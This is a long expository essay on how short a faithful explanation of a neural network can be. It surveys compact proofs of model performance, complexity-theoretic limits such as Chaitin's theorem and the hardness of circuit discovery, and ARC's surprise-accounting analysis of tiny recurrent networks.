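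The other restriction is that the trace is finite. A table can always describe a finite trace exactly, so for the 10,000 additions the theorem can never require more than about 76,000 bits plus a certificate. The package also implies nothing about questions outside the trace, such as 100 + 5. Extending the trace to everything a deployed model might receive would make the table astronomically long. The certificate would also become a problem, because confirming that an explanation never errs can require running the function on exponentially many inputs when nothing is known about how the function works. A shorter check has to use the network's structure.

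### Compact proofs

Researchers can measure the full length of an explanation with a compact proof, a formal proof of a bound on a model's performance that takes much less computation than checking every input. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much compression researchers have achieved.

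Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on Max-of-K, the task of finding the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, the model receives four numbers from 0 to 63. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 such models, which average 99.92% accuracy.

The models attend most to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 56, 57, 56, 56, the 57 receives about 53% of the attention, and the three copies of 56 share the rest. When the numbers are further apart, the largest receives almost all the attention.

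The proofs have two components. One is a general argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this kind. The other is a record of running that program on the weights of a particular model. The record is by far the longer component, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. In the brute-force proof, the program simply runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one, which they call the cubic proof, works like this:

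1. Split the model's calculation into the attention scores, the copying, and a direct path from the last number to the output.
2. Replace each sequence with simpler ones that contain at most three different values: its largest number, its last number and one other. For 12, 40, 57, 33, these include 12, 12, 57, 33 and 40, 40, 57, 33.
3. Check the simpler sequences, assuming the worst possible order of the numbers. This assumption loses little, because the models hardly use position.
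4. Count the original sequence as correct only if the model passes on all of its simpler versions.

The second step is valid because an attention head outputs a weighted average. A mixture of 12 and 40 can't do more harm to the model's answer than the worse of the two would alone. The program now has to check combinations of three values instead of four, and it can reuse many intermediate results.

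Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for a few of them. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model fully, assuming the proof's account of its structure is right.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
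| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so these drops reflect what the proofs fail to establish.

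The averaging trick shows how knowledge of a model can improve a bound without making the proof much longer. Suppose a program must find a lower bound on the sum of two quantities that depend on y. The first is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The second is about 0 when y = 1 and about 10 when y = 2, give or take 1. The sum is never below 9, but a program that minimises each quantity separately gets −1, because it assumes y = 2 for the first and y = 1 for the second. If it first moves the second quantity's average for each y into the first quantity, the first becomes 10 in both cases, the second varies only between −1 and 1, and the program gets 9. The trick works only if someone knows which quantities vary with y and which barely change.

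Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of similar length give better bounds on models that fit the explanation more closely. They measured fit by how close a model's attention scores come to depending on a single direction, which represents the size of the number attended to. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, fit explained 41% of the variation in the bound. The trend supports using compact proofs to measure understanding, although much of the variation has other causes.

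### Small errors that add up

A simplified explanation always differs slightly from the network, and a proof based on it has to allow for these errors. If researchers don't know how the errors combine, they have to assume the worst case. One hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without any information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 100.

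Gross and colleagues encountered this even in their tiny models. One direction, around 620 times as strong as the next, almost perfectly describes the table of attention scores. That table is the product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the allowance for error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but a compact proof is meant to save that kind of computation.

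They call this "compounding structureless noise", and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a network could have a simple mechanism and still lack a compact proof, because the proof would also have to account for the errors the mechanism doesn't explain. They suggest that one might settle for an argument about what typically happens instead of the worst case. Surprise accounting, a count in bits that includes the coincidences an explanation relies on, is one way to check such arguments.

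### Proofs about modular addition and permutations

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, the component where most of the suspected heuristics are. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP in networks that add modulo 59 with the Pizza method, which requires the MLP to double an angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed that the MLP does this, but they did so by running it on every input, which doesn't compress anything.

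Each of the MLP's 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency and peaks at its own point in the cycle, its phase. Yip and colleagues noticed that a neuron's phase on the output side is almost exactly twice its phase on the input side. They interpret each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve, so that adding up the neurons approximates the area:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

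Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is the frequency and φ is the phase, which runs through a full cycle. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer. As long as the phases are spread fairly evenly, this one formula replaces hundreds of separate descriptions.

Yip and colleagues bounded how far the neurons' total can differ from the true area using only the widths of the rectangles and a limit on how steep the curve gets. They could compute the bound from the weights, without running the MLP on all 3,481 inputs. For the four main frequencies of one network, it guarantees a relative error of at most 48% to 70% in the nonlinear part of the calculation, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. A bound of 100% would be worthless, so the proof supports the explanation, but it captures little of the network's precision. They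 attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling, an effect they can't yet calculate efficiently.

They repeated the analysis on another 150 networks. Across the whole set, 100 networks had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. In those 100, the area approximation was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The median guaranteed error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

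Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and 14,400 possible questions. One earlier team had explained such networks by matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another by neurons that treat certain sets of rearrangements, called cosets, alike. Wu and colleagues found further structure that accounts for both observations, and turned their explanation into a proof:

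1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its logit for the correct answer exceeds all others. The idealised network is so symmetric that this lead is the same for every question, and one run is enough to find it.
3. For each question, calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the question as correct if the lead is larger than that limit.

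On 100 trained networks, this proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but for about half the guarantee was close to 0%. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks deviate from the explanation, for example because they lack some of the required neurons, so the proof had exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding that ordinary inspection could have missed.

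The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that it is worthless, because its observations about single neurons are correct. But it leaves too many weights unspecified, and the proof they built from it may also have been looser than necessary. The causal interventions that the coset team offered as support gave similar results on a network for which the coset explanation can't be right. So although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one.

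### Attempts on larger models

People wrote all these proofs by hand for networks with one hidden layer or one attention layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. The proof treats each feature as if it acted alone, then allows for the error this causes. At every layer, the total allowance is

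new error = K × previous error + error added by this layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the allowance after 32 layers would exceed 40 million.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model. One reason is that several features usually act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for such overlaps raised this to 80% but made its reconstruction of the activations 20% less accurate. The overlap therefore comes partly from how the crosscoder describes the network, and a better description might reduce it further.

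*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles pretrained transformers by proving more limited claims. It starts with an observation about one input, such as that an attention head focuses on certain tokens, and proves that the observation holds for all sufficiently similar inputs. To keep the error bound from growing too large after one layer, it approximates the whole stack of layers at once, around the original input. Because each guarantee holds only in the neighbourhood of one input, covering a model's normal use would take a vast number of neighbourhoods and a selector to choose among them. The complete explanation would have to include both.

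### Where the measures disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that the simplicity of an explanation can mean the number of things it refers to, its description length or its Kolmogorov complexity. Reports of bags of heuristics mostly count things, such as neurons or rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that counting treats a very complicated part and a trivial one as equal.

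| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Neurons, features or rules | The complexity of each part and any pattern among them |
| Two-part code | Bits for the explanation and its corrections | Adapters, and the work of checking the corrections |
| Complete package | Bits for everything needed to use and check the explanation without the network | Inputs outside the trace, and the network's internal steps |
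| Compact proof | Computation needed for a guarantee, and how tight it is | True observations that nobody can yet turn into a bound |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a score that subtracts an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. When both terms are in bits, the score is the negative of the two-part code's length. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change improves the score. This guards against adding a new heuristic for every awkward case, because each addition has to save more bits in corrections than it takes to describe.

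The hypothetical network with 208 overlapping neurons has many parts but does well on every other measure. Its recipe is short, and its proof is also short, because checking that all 208 neurons follow the recipe is enough to show that the right answer always scores highest, without running the 10,000 additions.

Length in bits and length in computation can also differ. A program that runs a Max-of-K model on every sequence takes only a few lines, yet it produces the longest proof in the table. The earlier machine with random answers has an incompressible table but a very short safety proof. *Explanation* (2023), an essay on ethics and logic, combines the two kinds of length by calling an explanation deeper if its program is both shorter and faster. It also points out that a weather program together with its sensor data would count as an explanation of the forecast, although nobody could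 follow the computation step by step, a problem that none of these measures solves.

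## What theorems say about how short an explanation can be

Mathematicians can prove that some objects have no short description, but it is much harder to prove this about a trained network. The theorems in several papers on the limits of explanation are weaker than the papers' titles suggest.

### Counting short programs

Most objects have no description much shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits but only 2⁸⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 80 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2²⁰ (about a million) has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. In general, fewer than one in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter.

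This applies to objects picked at random, such as the earlier table of 10,000 random answers from 0 to 198. Fewer than one such table in 2^75,000 has a program shorter than 1,000 bits. The addition table, which people wanted the network to learn, is one of these exceptions.

Trained networks are far from random strings too. Training starts from random weights but changes them to fit data full of regularities. Engineers routinely round a model's parameters from 16 bits to 4, which cuts its length by three quarters and usually changes its behaviour only slightly. A random string could not be shortened this much with so little effect. But the rounded model is still very long. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* estimates that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so a model with 7 billion parameters of 4 bits each would take seven years to read.

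The counting argument does set a firm limit on how short a description of arbitrary facts can be. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people. Birthdays follow almost no pattern and take about 8.5 bits each, so any description that reproduces them all needs about 8.5 million bits. But the mechanism that retrieves them might have a short explanation, such as "look up the name and return the date stored with it". A network can therefore need a long description because it stores many facts, even if its mechanism is simple.

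### The training recipe as a description

In 2019, the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their weights, and conjectured that the same may be true of brains.

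A complete recipe for the weights needs the training data, their order and the random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices), as well as the code. For a large language model, the data make the recipe very long. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is roughly 2,000 times the length of Llama3-8B's weights, so even excellent compression of the text would leave the recipe longer than the weights.

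The recipe is much shorter when a program generates the data. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, so its recipe consists of the rules of Othello, a game generator, the training code and a few seeds. If the language already includes the standard software libraries, the recipe might take 100,000 bits, compared with 400 million for the weights. It reproduces the network exactly if the computation runs identically each time, so Othello-GPT has low Kolmogorov complexity.

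Yet someone who has only the recipe can't tell which neurons detect a legal move or when the network will make a mistake. To predict a single move, they would have to repeat the whole training run and then run the network. They also can't tell what would happen if they ablated a neuron, or what two networks trained with different seeds have in common. The recipe does help explain why the network predicts legal moves at all, which is the kind of understanding Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, but it doesn't describe the mechanism.

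In theorems based on Kolmogorov complexity, any program counts as a description, including the training recipe, so no such theorem can show that Othello-GPT needs a description longer than about 100,000 bits. To show that a network has no short explanation in a more useful sense, we would have to restrict what counts as an explanation, for example by requiring it to match the network's internal steps or to give answers quickly.

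### The Complexity Gap Theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* treats both a model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. Its Complexity Gap Theorem states that if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, so g must differ from f on at least one input.

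The theorem follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't establish how complex any particular model is, or that a shorter explanation is often wrong. For the statement that Llama3.1-8B adds correctly, the theorem could guarantee only that there is at least one mistake, whereas testing the model revealed 200.

An exact description can be very long even when a short one is almost as accurate. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* proves this with a construction. It starts with a simple rule that gives each possible answer a probability, then moves a tiny amount of probability to one answer that no short program can produce. Anyone with an exact description of the new probabilities could find that answer by comparing them with the simple rule, so the exact description must be about as long as the answer. The simple rule still predicts almost perfectly, and its loss in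 accuracy can be made as small as one likes, however much longer the exact description is.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* also claims that if a function assigns 0 or 1 at random to each of 2ⁿ inputs, any program even slightly shorter than the full table of its outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because a program that stores 90% of the table and answers 0 for the rest is wrong on only about 5% of the inputs. The paper's proof works only for programs up to about 18% of the table's length, or roughly 180,000 bits for a million inputs.

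Under the corrected result, a random function still has no short explanation that is even approximately right, but tolerating errors on a quarter of the inputs reduces the required length by about four fifths. Tolerating some errors may shorten the explanation of a trained network even more, because its behaviour is far more regular.

The paper makes a similar argument about smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually as the inputs change. Such a function can be described approximately by dividing the input space into small cells and recording one value for each. Ten divisions per input give 100 cells for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Some smooth functions do need descriptions that grow this fast with the number of inputs. But the paper states its lower bound for all smooth functions, and a function that always outputs zero is an exception, so a large number of inputs doesn't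 rule out a short explanation.

### Surprise plus explanation

The main theorem of *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* connects the length of an explanation to how well the model predicts. Let x be a prompt and y an answer to it. The model gives this answer the probability Q(y|x). The explanation has a length of ℓ bits, and a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision. Then:

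−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, or its surprise in bits. It has the same form as the corrections in a two-part code. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the answer when given the prompt. The constant c is the same for all models, prompts and answers. Surprise plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the answer, up to small terms. This bound also holds for averages over many prompts.

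The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probabilities of all possible answers.
2. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each answer, each as wide as the probability of its answer.
3. Identify the answer y by a binary fraction that lies in its interval. A wide interval needs only a few digits, and the number of digits is at most the surprise plus 4.
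4. Join the explanation, these digits and a fixed decoder into one program. Given the prompt, it prints y, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) pays for marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

A model that predicts complex answers well therefore can't have a short, completely faithful explanation. But the inequality applies to one prompt at a time, and C(y|x) is never larger than the length of the answer plus a constant, because a program can always print an answer by quoting it. For a one-page answer of about 24,000 bits, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than a page, however large the model is. The paper notes that an explanation covering all prompts must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for a single prompt, but this lower bound is only about the length of one answer.

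Treating a long list of prompts as a single prompt, and all their answers as a single answer, gives a stronger limit. If the model has memorised a million birthdays, its surprise at the right answers is close to zero and their complexity is about 8.5 million bits, so the explanation must supply nearly all of those bits. If the prompts instead ask for the results of a million coin tosses that the model has never seen, the complexity of the answers and the model's surprise are both a million bits, so the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. It sets one only when a model correctly predicts things that no short program could. A similar argument underlies the theorem about complete packages.

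It is an open question whether most of what language models do is of this kind. The paper acknowledges that nobody can realistically compute the average complexity of the answers in a real environment. It hypothesizes that this complexity is high, on the grounds that nobody managed to generate good text before large models existed. That history shows that a short program for generating good text is hard to find, but one could still exist.

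The limit is much lower when an explanation covers only part of the behaviour. If it only has to predict whether each answer is odd or even, y is one bit per prompt, and the inequality requires almost no length for one prompt and at most a million bits for a million prompts. If the property is the same for every prompt, such as "the answer is at most 198", the list of results is "yes" repeated a million times. A one-line program can print that list, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a long explanation.

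The proof also allows for less precise explanations, since it doesn't require the calculated probabilities to match the network's. If an explanation gives slightly different probabilities, the same inequality applies with the explanation's surprise in place of the model's. An explanation can therefore be shorter than the faithful one if it predicts complex answers less well. The paper leaves the question of how much shorter to future work.

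### Short rules without shortcuts

A process can have a short description and still take a lot of computation to predict. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do necessarily takes roughly as much computation as running it. His best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that a fixed rule fills in row by row. The first row has a single black cell. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the three cells above it. If at least one of the middle and right cells is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left one. Otherwise it takes the same colour as the left one.

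The column below the first black cell begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and keeps looking like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are black. A program of a few hundred bits can print the colours of all billion cells, but finding the billionth by filling in the rows means colouring on the order of 10¹⁸ cells.

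Irreducibility is a conjecture even for Rule 30. One of the prizes is for determining whether finding the nth cell of the centre column always takes effort at least proportional to n. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, nobody has proved whether the column ever starts repeating either. But some facts about the automaton are easy to prove without filling in any rows. The pattern spreads by at most one cell per row in each direction, so a cell 1,000 places from the centre must be white in row 500.

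A table of random numbers is the opposite case. It has no short description, but one can look up any entry immediately.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram uses very simple learning systems to study how training could produce mechanisms that nobody can explain. One is a three-colour cellular automaton, whose rule lists a result for each of the 27 combinations of three neighbouring cells. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern would survive for exactly 40 steps and then die out. He started from a rule that produces nothing, changed one result at random, and discarded the change if it moved the lifetime further from 40. He repeated this many times until he had a rule that worked. Other runs produced different rules, and Wolfram could not see a clear procedure for reaching 40 in any of them.

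The rule takes only about 43 bits to write down, and running it for 40 steps is easy. But the only explanation we have for why the pattern dies at step 40, rather than step 39 or 41, is that the steps happen to turn out that way. Wolfram concludes that machine learning usually finds computations that happen to work instead of building an understandable mechanism. He expects pockets of regularity in any such system, but not a general account of how it works.

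Another experiment suggests that training can miss a simple solution. Each cell can follow either of two rules at each step, and the goal is a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. Wolfram could achieve this by placing the second rule at one well-chosen position, but random changes usually led to a complicated arrangement. An untidy mechanism is therefore not evidence that the task requires one.

The weak point in this argument is that Wolfram judges the mechanisms mainly by looking at pictures of them. The weights of networks that do modular addition also looked like noise until researchers found the Fourier features, so a mechanism that looks random may still have a short explanation. Wolfram also trains his systems by making random changes to a discrete rule, whereas training a neural network adjusts its weights gradually, which may favour more regular solutions.

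The newsletter Hyperdimensional applies the idea to large networks and suggests that more powerful networks may be harder to interpret. But a single pass through Llama3-8B's 32 layers takes a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut to predict one answer. A useful shortcut would establish something about a vast number of inputs without running the network on each. The compact proofs for the Max-of-K models did this, so these networks are reducible in the sense that matters for verification. Irreducibility in Wolfram's original sense is a more serious concern for systems that write thousands of reasoning steps, where each step depends on the previous ones.

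### The difficulty of finding small circuits

Even if a short explanation exists, researchers may be unable to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an MLP contains a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

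Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, had already shown why small circuits are so hard to find. Their proof uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of people includes k who all know each other. For any such group, they construct an MLP with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that a sufficient circuit with k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exists only if the group includes k people who all know each other. For k = 4, that is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found no fast method.

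The difficulty depends on what researchers ask for:

| Task | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that gives the same output | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Find neurons that activate on one set of inputs and not on another | Fast | Unknown |

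Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it. Checking it on every possible input is much harder, which is why the first task becomes more difficult in the last column. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the researchers' test prompts but fail on others. They also proved that the problem remains hard even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, and even when the network has few layers.

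The third task is easy because one can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs that last neuron, but many of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a widely used automatic method for finding circuits works in much the same way. The circuits it finds can be useful, but they aren't necessarily minimal.

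Sorting neurons into heuristics resembles the last task, since researchers can check each neuron separately against a list of rules. They can therefore find a bag of heuristics fairly easily, even in a network whose smallest circuit is too hard to find. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their individual effects, so their figure of about 3,200 neurons is an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. This ranking could miss a much smaller circuit, for example if some neurons matter only in combination.

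Backups cause a similar problem. To find out whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a group of 20, one can test all of the roughly one million combinations. A group of 200 has about 10⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to test.

These results assume P ≠ NP and a related conjecture, both widely believed but unproved. They also concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode hard puzzles, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because existing methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits, but poor methods could also explain those failures. Programs that solve NP-complete problems often succeed on large practical cases, and the results for single inputs would allow researchers to apply such programs to circuits. However, even a fast method for finding small circuits wouldn't uncover a short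 recipe like the one behind the 208 overlapping neurons.

### Chaitin's limit

Researchers who can't find a short explanation of a network might want to prove that there isn't one. In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that such a proof is impossible for large objects if any program counts as an explanation. His result concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For each consistent system that can express statements about program length, there is a number L such that the system can't prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L bits.

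The argument works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a system can prove, for some string, that its shortest program is longer than a million bits.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length until it finds one that establishes this for some string, then prints that string.
3. This program contains the axioms, the rules, the search instructions and the number one million. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits.
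4. A program of 10,000 bits has now printed a string that supposedly has no program of a million bits or less. The system has proved something false that a computation can refute, so it is inconsistent.

The limit L is therefore roughly the length of the search program. For the usual axioms of mathematics, L is probably thousands of bits, while the weights of Llama3-8B take up 128 billion. Adding axioms raises L by only about their length. Proving that a network has no description shorter than 10 billion bits would therefore require axioms about 10 billion bits long.

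The same limit applies to explanations that allow some error. A proof that every program approximating a network's behaviour is longer than L bits would also prove that every program reproducing it exactly is longer than L bits, which is unprovable. So a large network may be explanatorily irreducible in this strict sense, but nobody can prove it for a particular network. Anyone who finds a short explanation, however, can show that one exists by presenting it for others to check.

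If someone tosses a fair coin a billion times, the counting argument makes it practically certain that the results have no description much shorter than a billion bits, even though no proof can establish this for that particular sequence. In a trained network, this reasoning works only for the parts that come from something random or arbitrary, such as memorised birthdays, because we know of no random process from which to calculate the odds for the rest.

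Chaitin's limit also doesn't apply if only certain kinds of explanation are allowed. For example, any decision tree that determines whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones needs 2²⁰ end points, or about a million, because every path must check all 20 bits. This is easy to prove, but it reveals little about explanations in general, since a one-line program does the same job.

A time limit is a more natural restriction, because an explanation that takes centuries to run is useless. With a time limit, irreducibility can be proved by running every shorter program and stopping each when its time is up. Ruling out all programs shorter than 30 bits takes about a billion runs, which is feasible. Each additional bit doubles the work, so ruling out all programs shorter than 300 bits, roughly the length of a program for addition, would take about 10⁹⁰ runs.

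## Trying to explain very small networks, and what the failures show

Nobody can prove that a large network has no short explanation, so the evidence has to come from people who search for one. A failed search is hard to interpret in a model with billions of parameters, because the researchers may have run out of time. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of small test networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. They are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 but couldn't fully explain it.

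### Judging an explanation by the estimate it gives

ARC regards an explanation of a network as a way to calculate how well the network performs. Researchers deduce the result, called a mechanistic estimate, from the network's weights and structure without running it on samples. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone has tried, a person relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) rules out this inference for mechanistic estimates. The 100 results count only for those 100 inputs until someone finds a reason in the network's structure why the others should also give 1.

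A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a network has to choose between ten positions, one mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10%, which anyone can make without looking at the weights. ARC therefore grades estimates, and one of its two methods is to compare their error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and running it once takes roughly 2,900 multiplications. With 1,000 random inputs, or about 3 million multiplications, sampling typically estimates the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. With 100 times as many inputs, the error falls to 0.07 points. A good explanation should let someone estimate the accuracy at least as well with the same amount of computation.

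ARC conjectures that this is possible for every kind of network, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. The estimator may use advice describing the network's structure. To stop the advice from just stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. But the advice can be about as long as the network itself, and people may be unable to read it, so a network may have no short explanation even if the principle is true.

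The other method is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much about a network's performance remains unexplained, including the coincidences the explanation relies on. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight on/off inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them, although its gates look haphazard. The total surprise changes as one notices more about it:

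1. Without any explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit and leaves 106.25 bits of surprise about the outputs, for a total of 107.25.
3. The NOT gates in the bottom half follow a pattern set by those in the top half. Checking this takes 15 bits and barely changes the total, which is now 107.17.
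4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits and shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the outputs are no longer surprising. The total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

The third step looks like a waste until the fourth. Someone who judged each observation by its immediate benefit would have dropped it.

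The method resembles a two-part code and, like one, depends on a choice of language. Noticing the OR gate adds only 1 bit because the count assumes that the gate could equally well have been an AND. The method also has a stopping rule. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the network. Picking one option out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of selection, and training selects a network's weights from a vast number of alternatives. For memorised facts, a lookup table can meet this standard if no other explanation has a lower total, so full understanding in this sense doesn't require a short explanation either.

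### Ten parameters and 40 bits

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a few values, the hidden neurons, that they update after each number:

new values = ReLU(W × old values + u × next number)

ReLU sets negative results to zero. The matrix W and the list u contain weights, and another set of weights turns the final values into one logit for each position. The test inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

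The smallest network ARC describes in detail reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. Its task is to find the second-largest number, which with two numbers is just the smaller one. In a version that ARC built by hand, every weight is 1 or −1. After the first number, x₀, one neuron holds ReLU(x₀) and the other ReLU(−x₀). After the second number, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The logit for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the logit for the second position is the reverse. For 3 and then 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0 and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position. This version is right for every pair of unequal numbers.

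The trained network has a similar layout but less tidy weights, and it gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong. To explain this accuracy, ARC looked at the second logit minus the first, which should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) splits into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers specific to that wedge.

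Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁. In those wedges, the network is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two wedges contain the line, so the network has to distinguish numbers that are almost equal, which requires a₀ and a₁ to be almost equal too. They agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in two thin slivers next to the line. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are spread evenly in all directions from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

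This estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure such a rare error. The surprise adds up as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons without changing what the network does | 0 |
| Check the signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
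| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that they agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise that remains about the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

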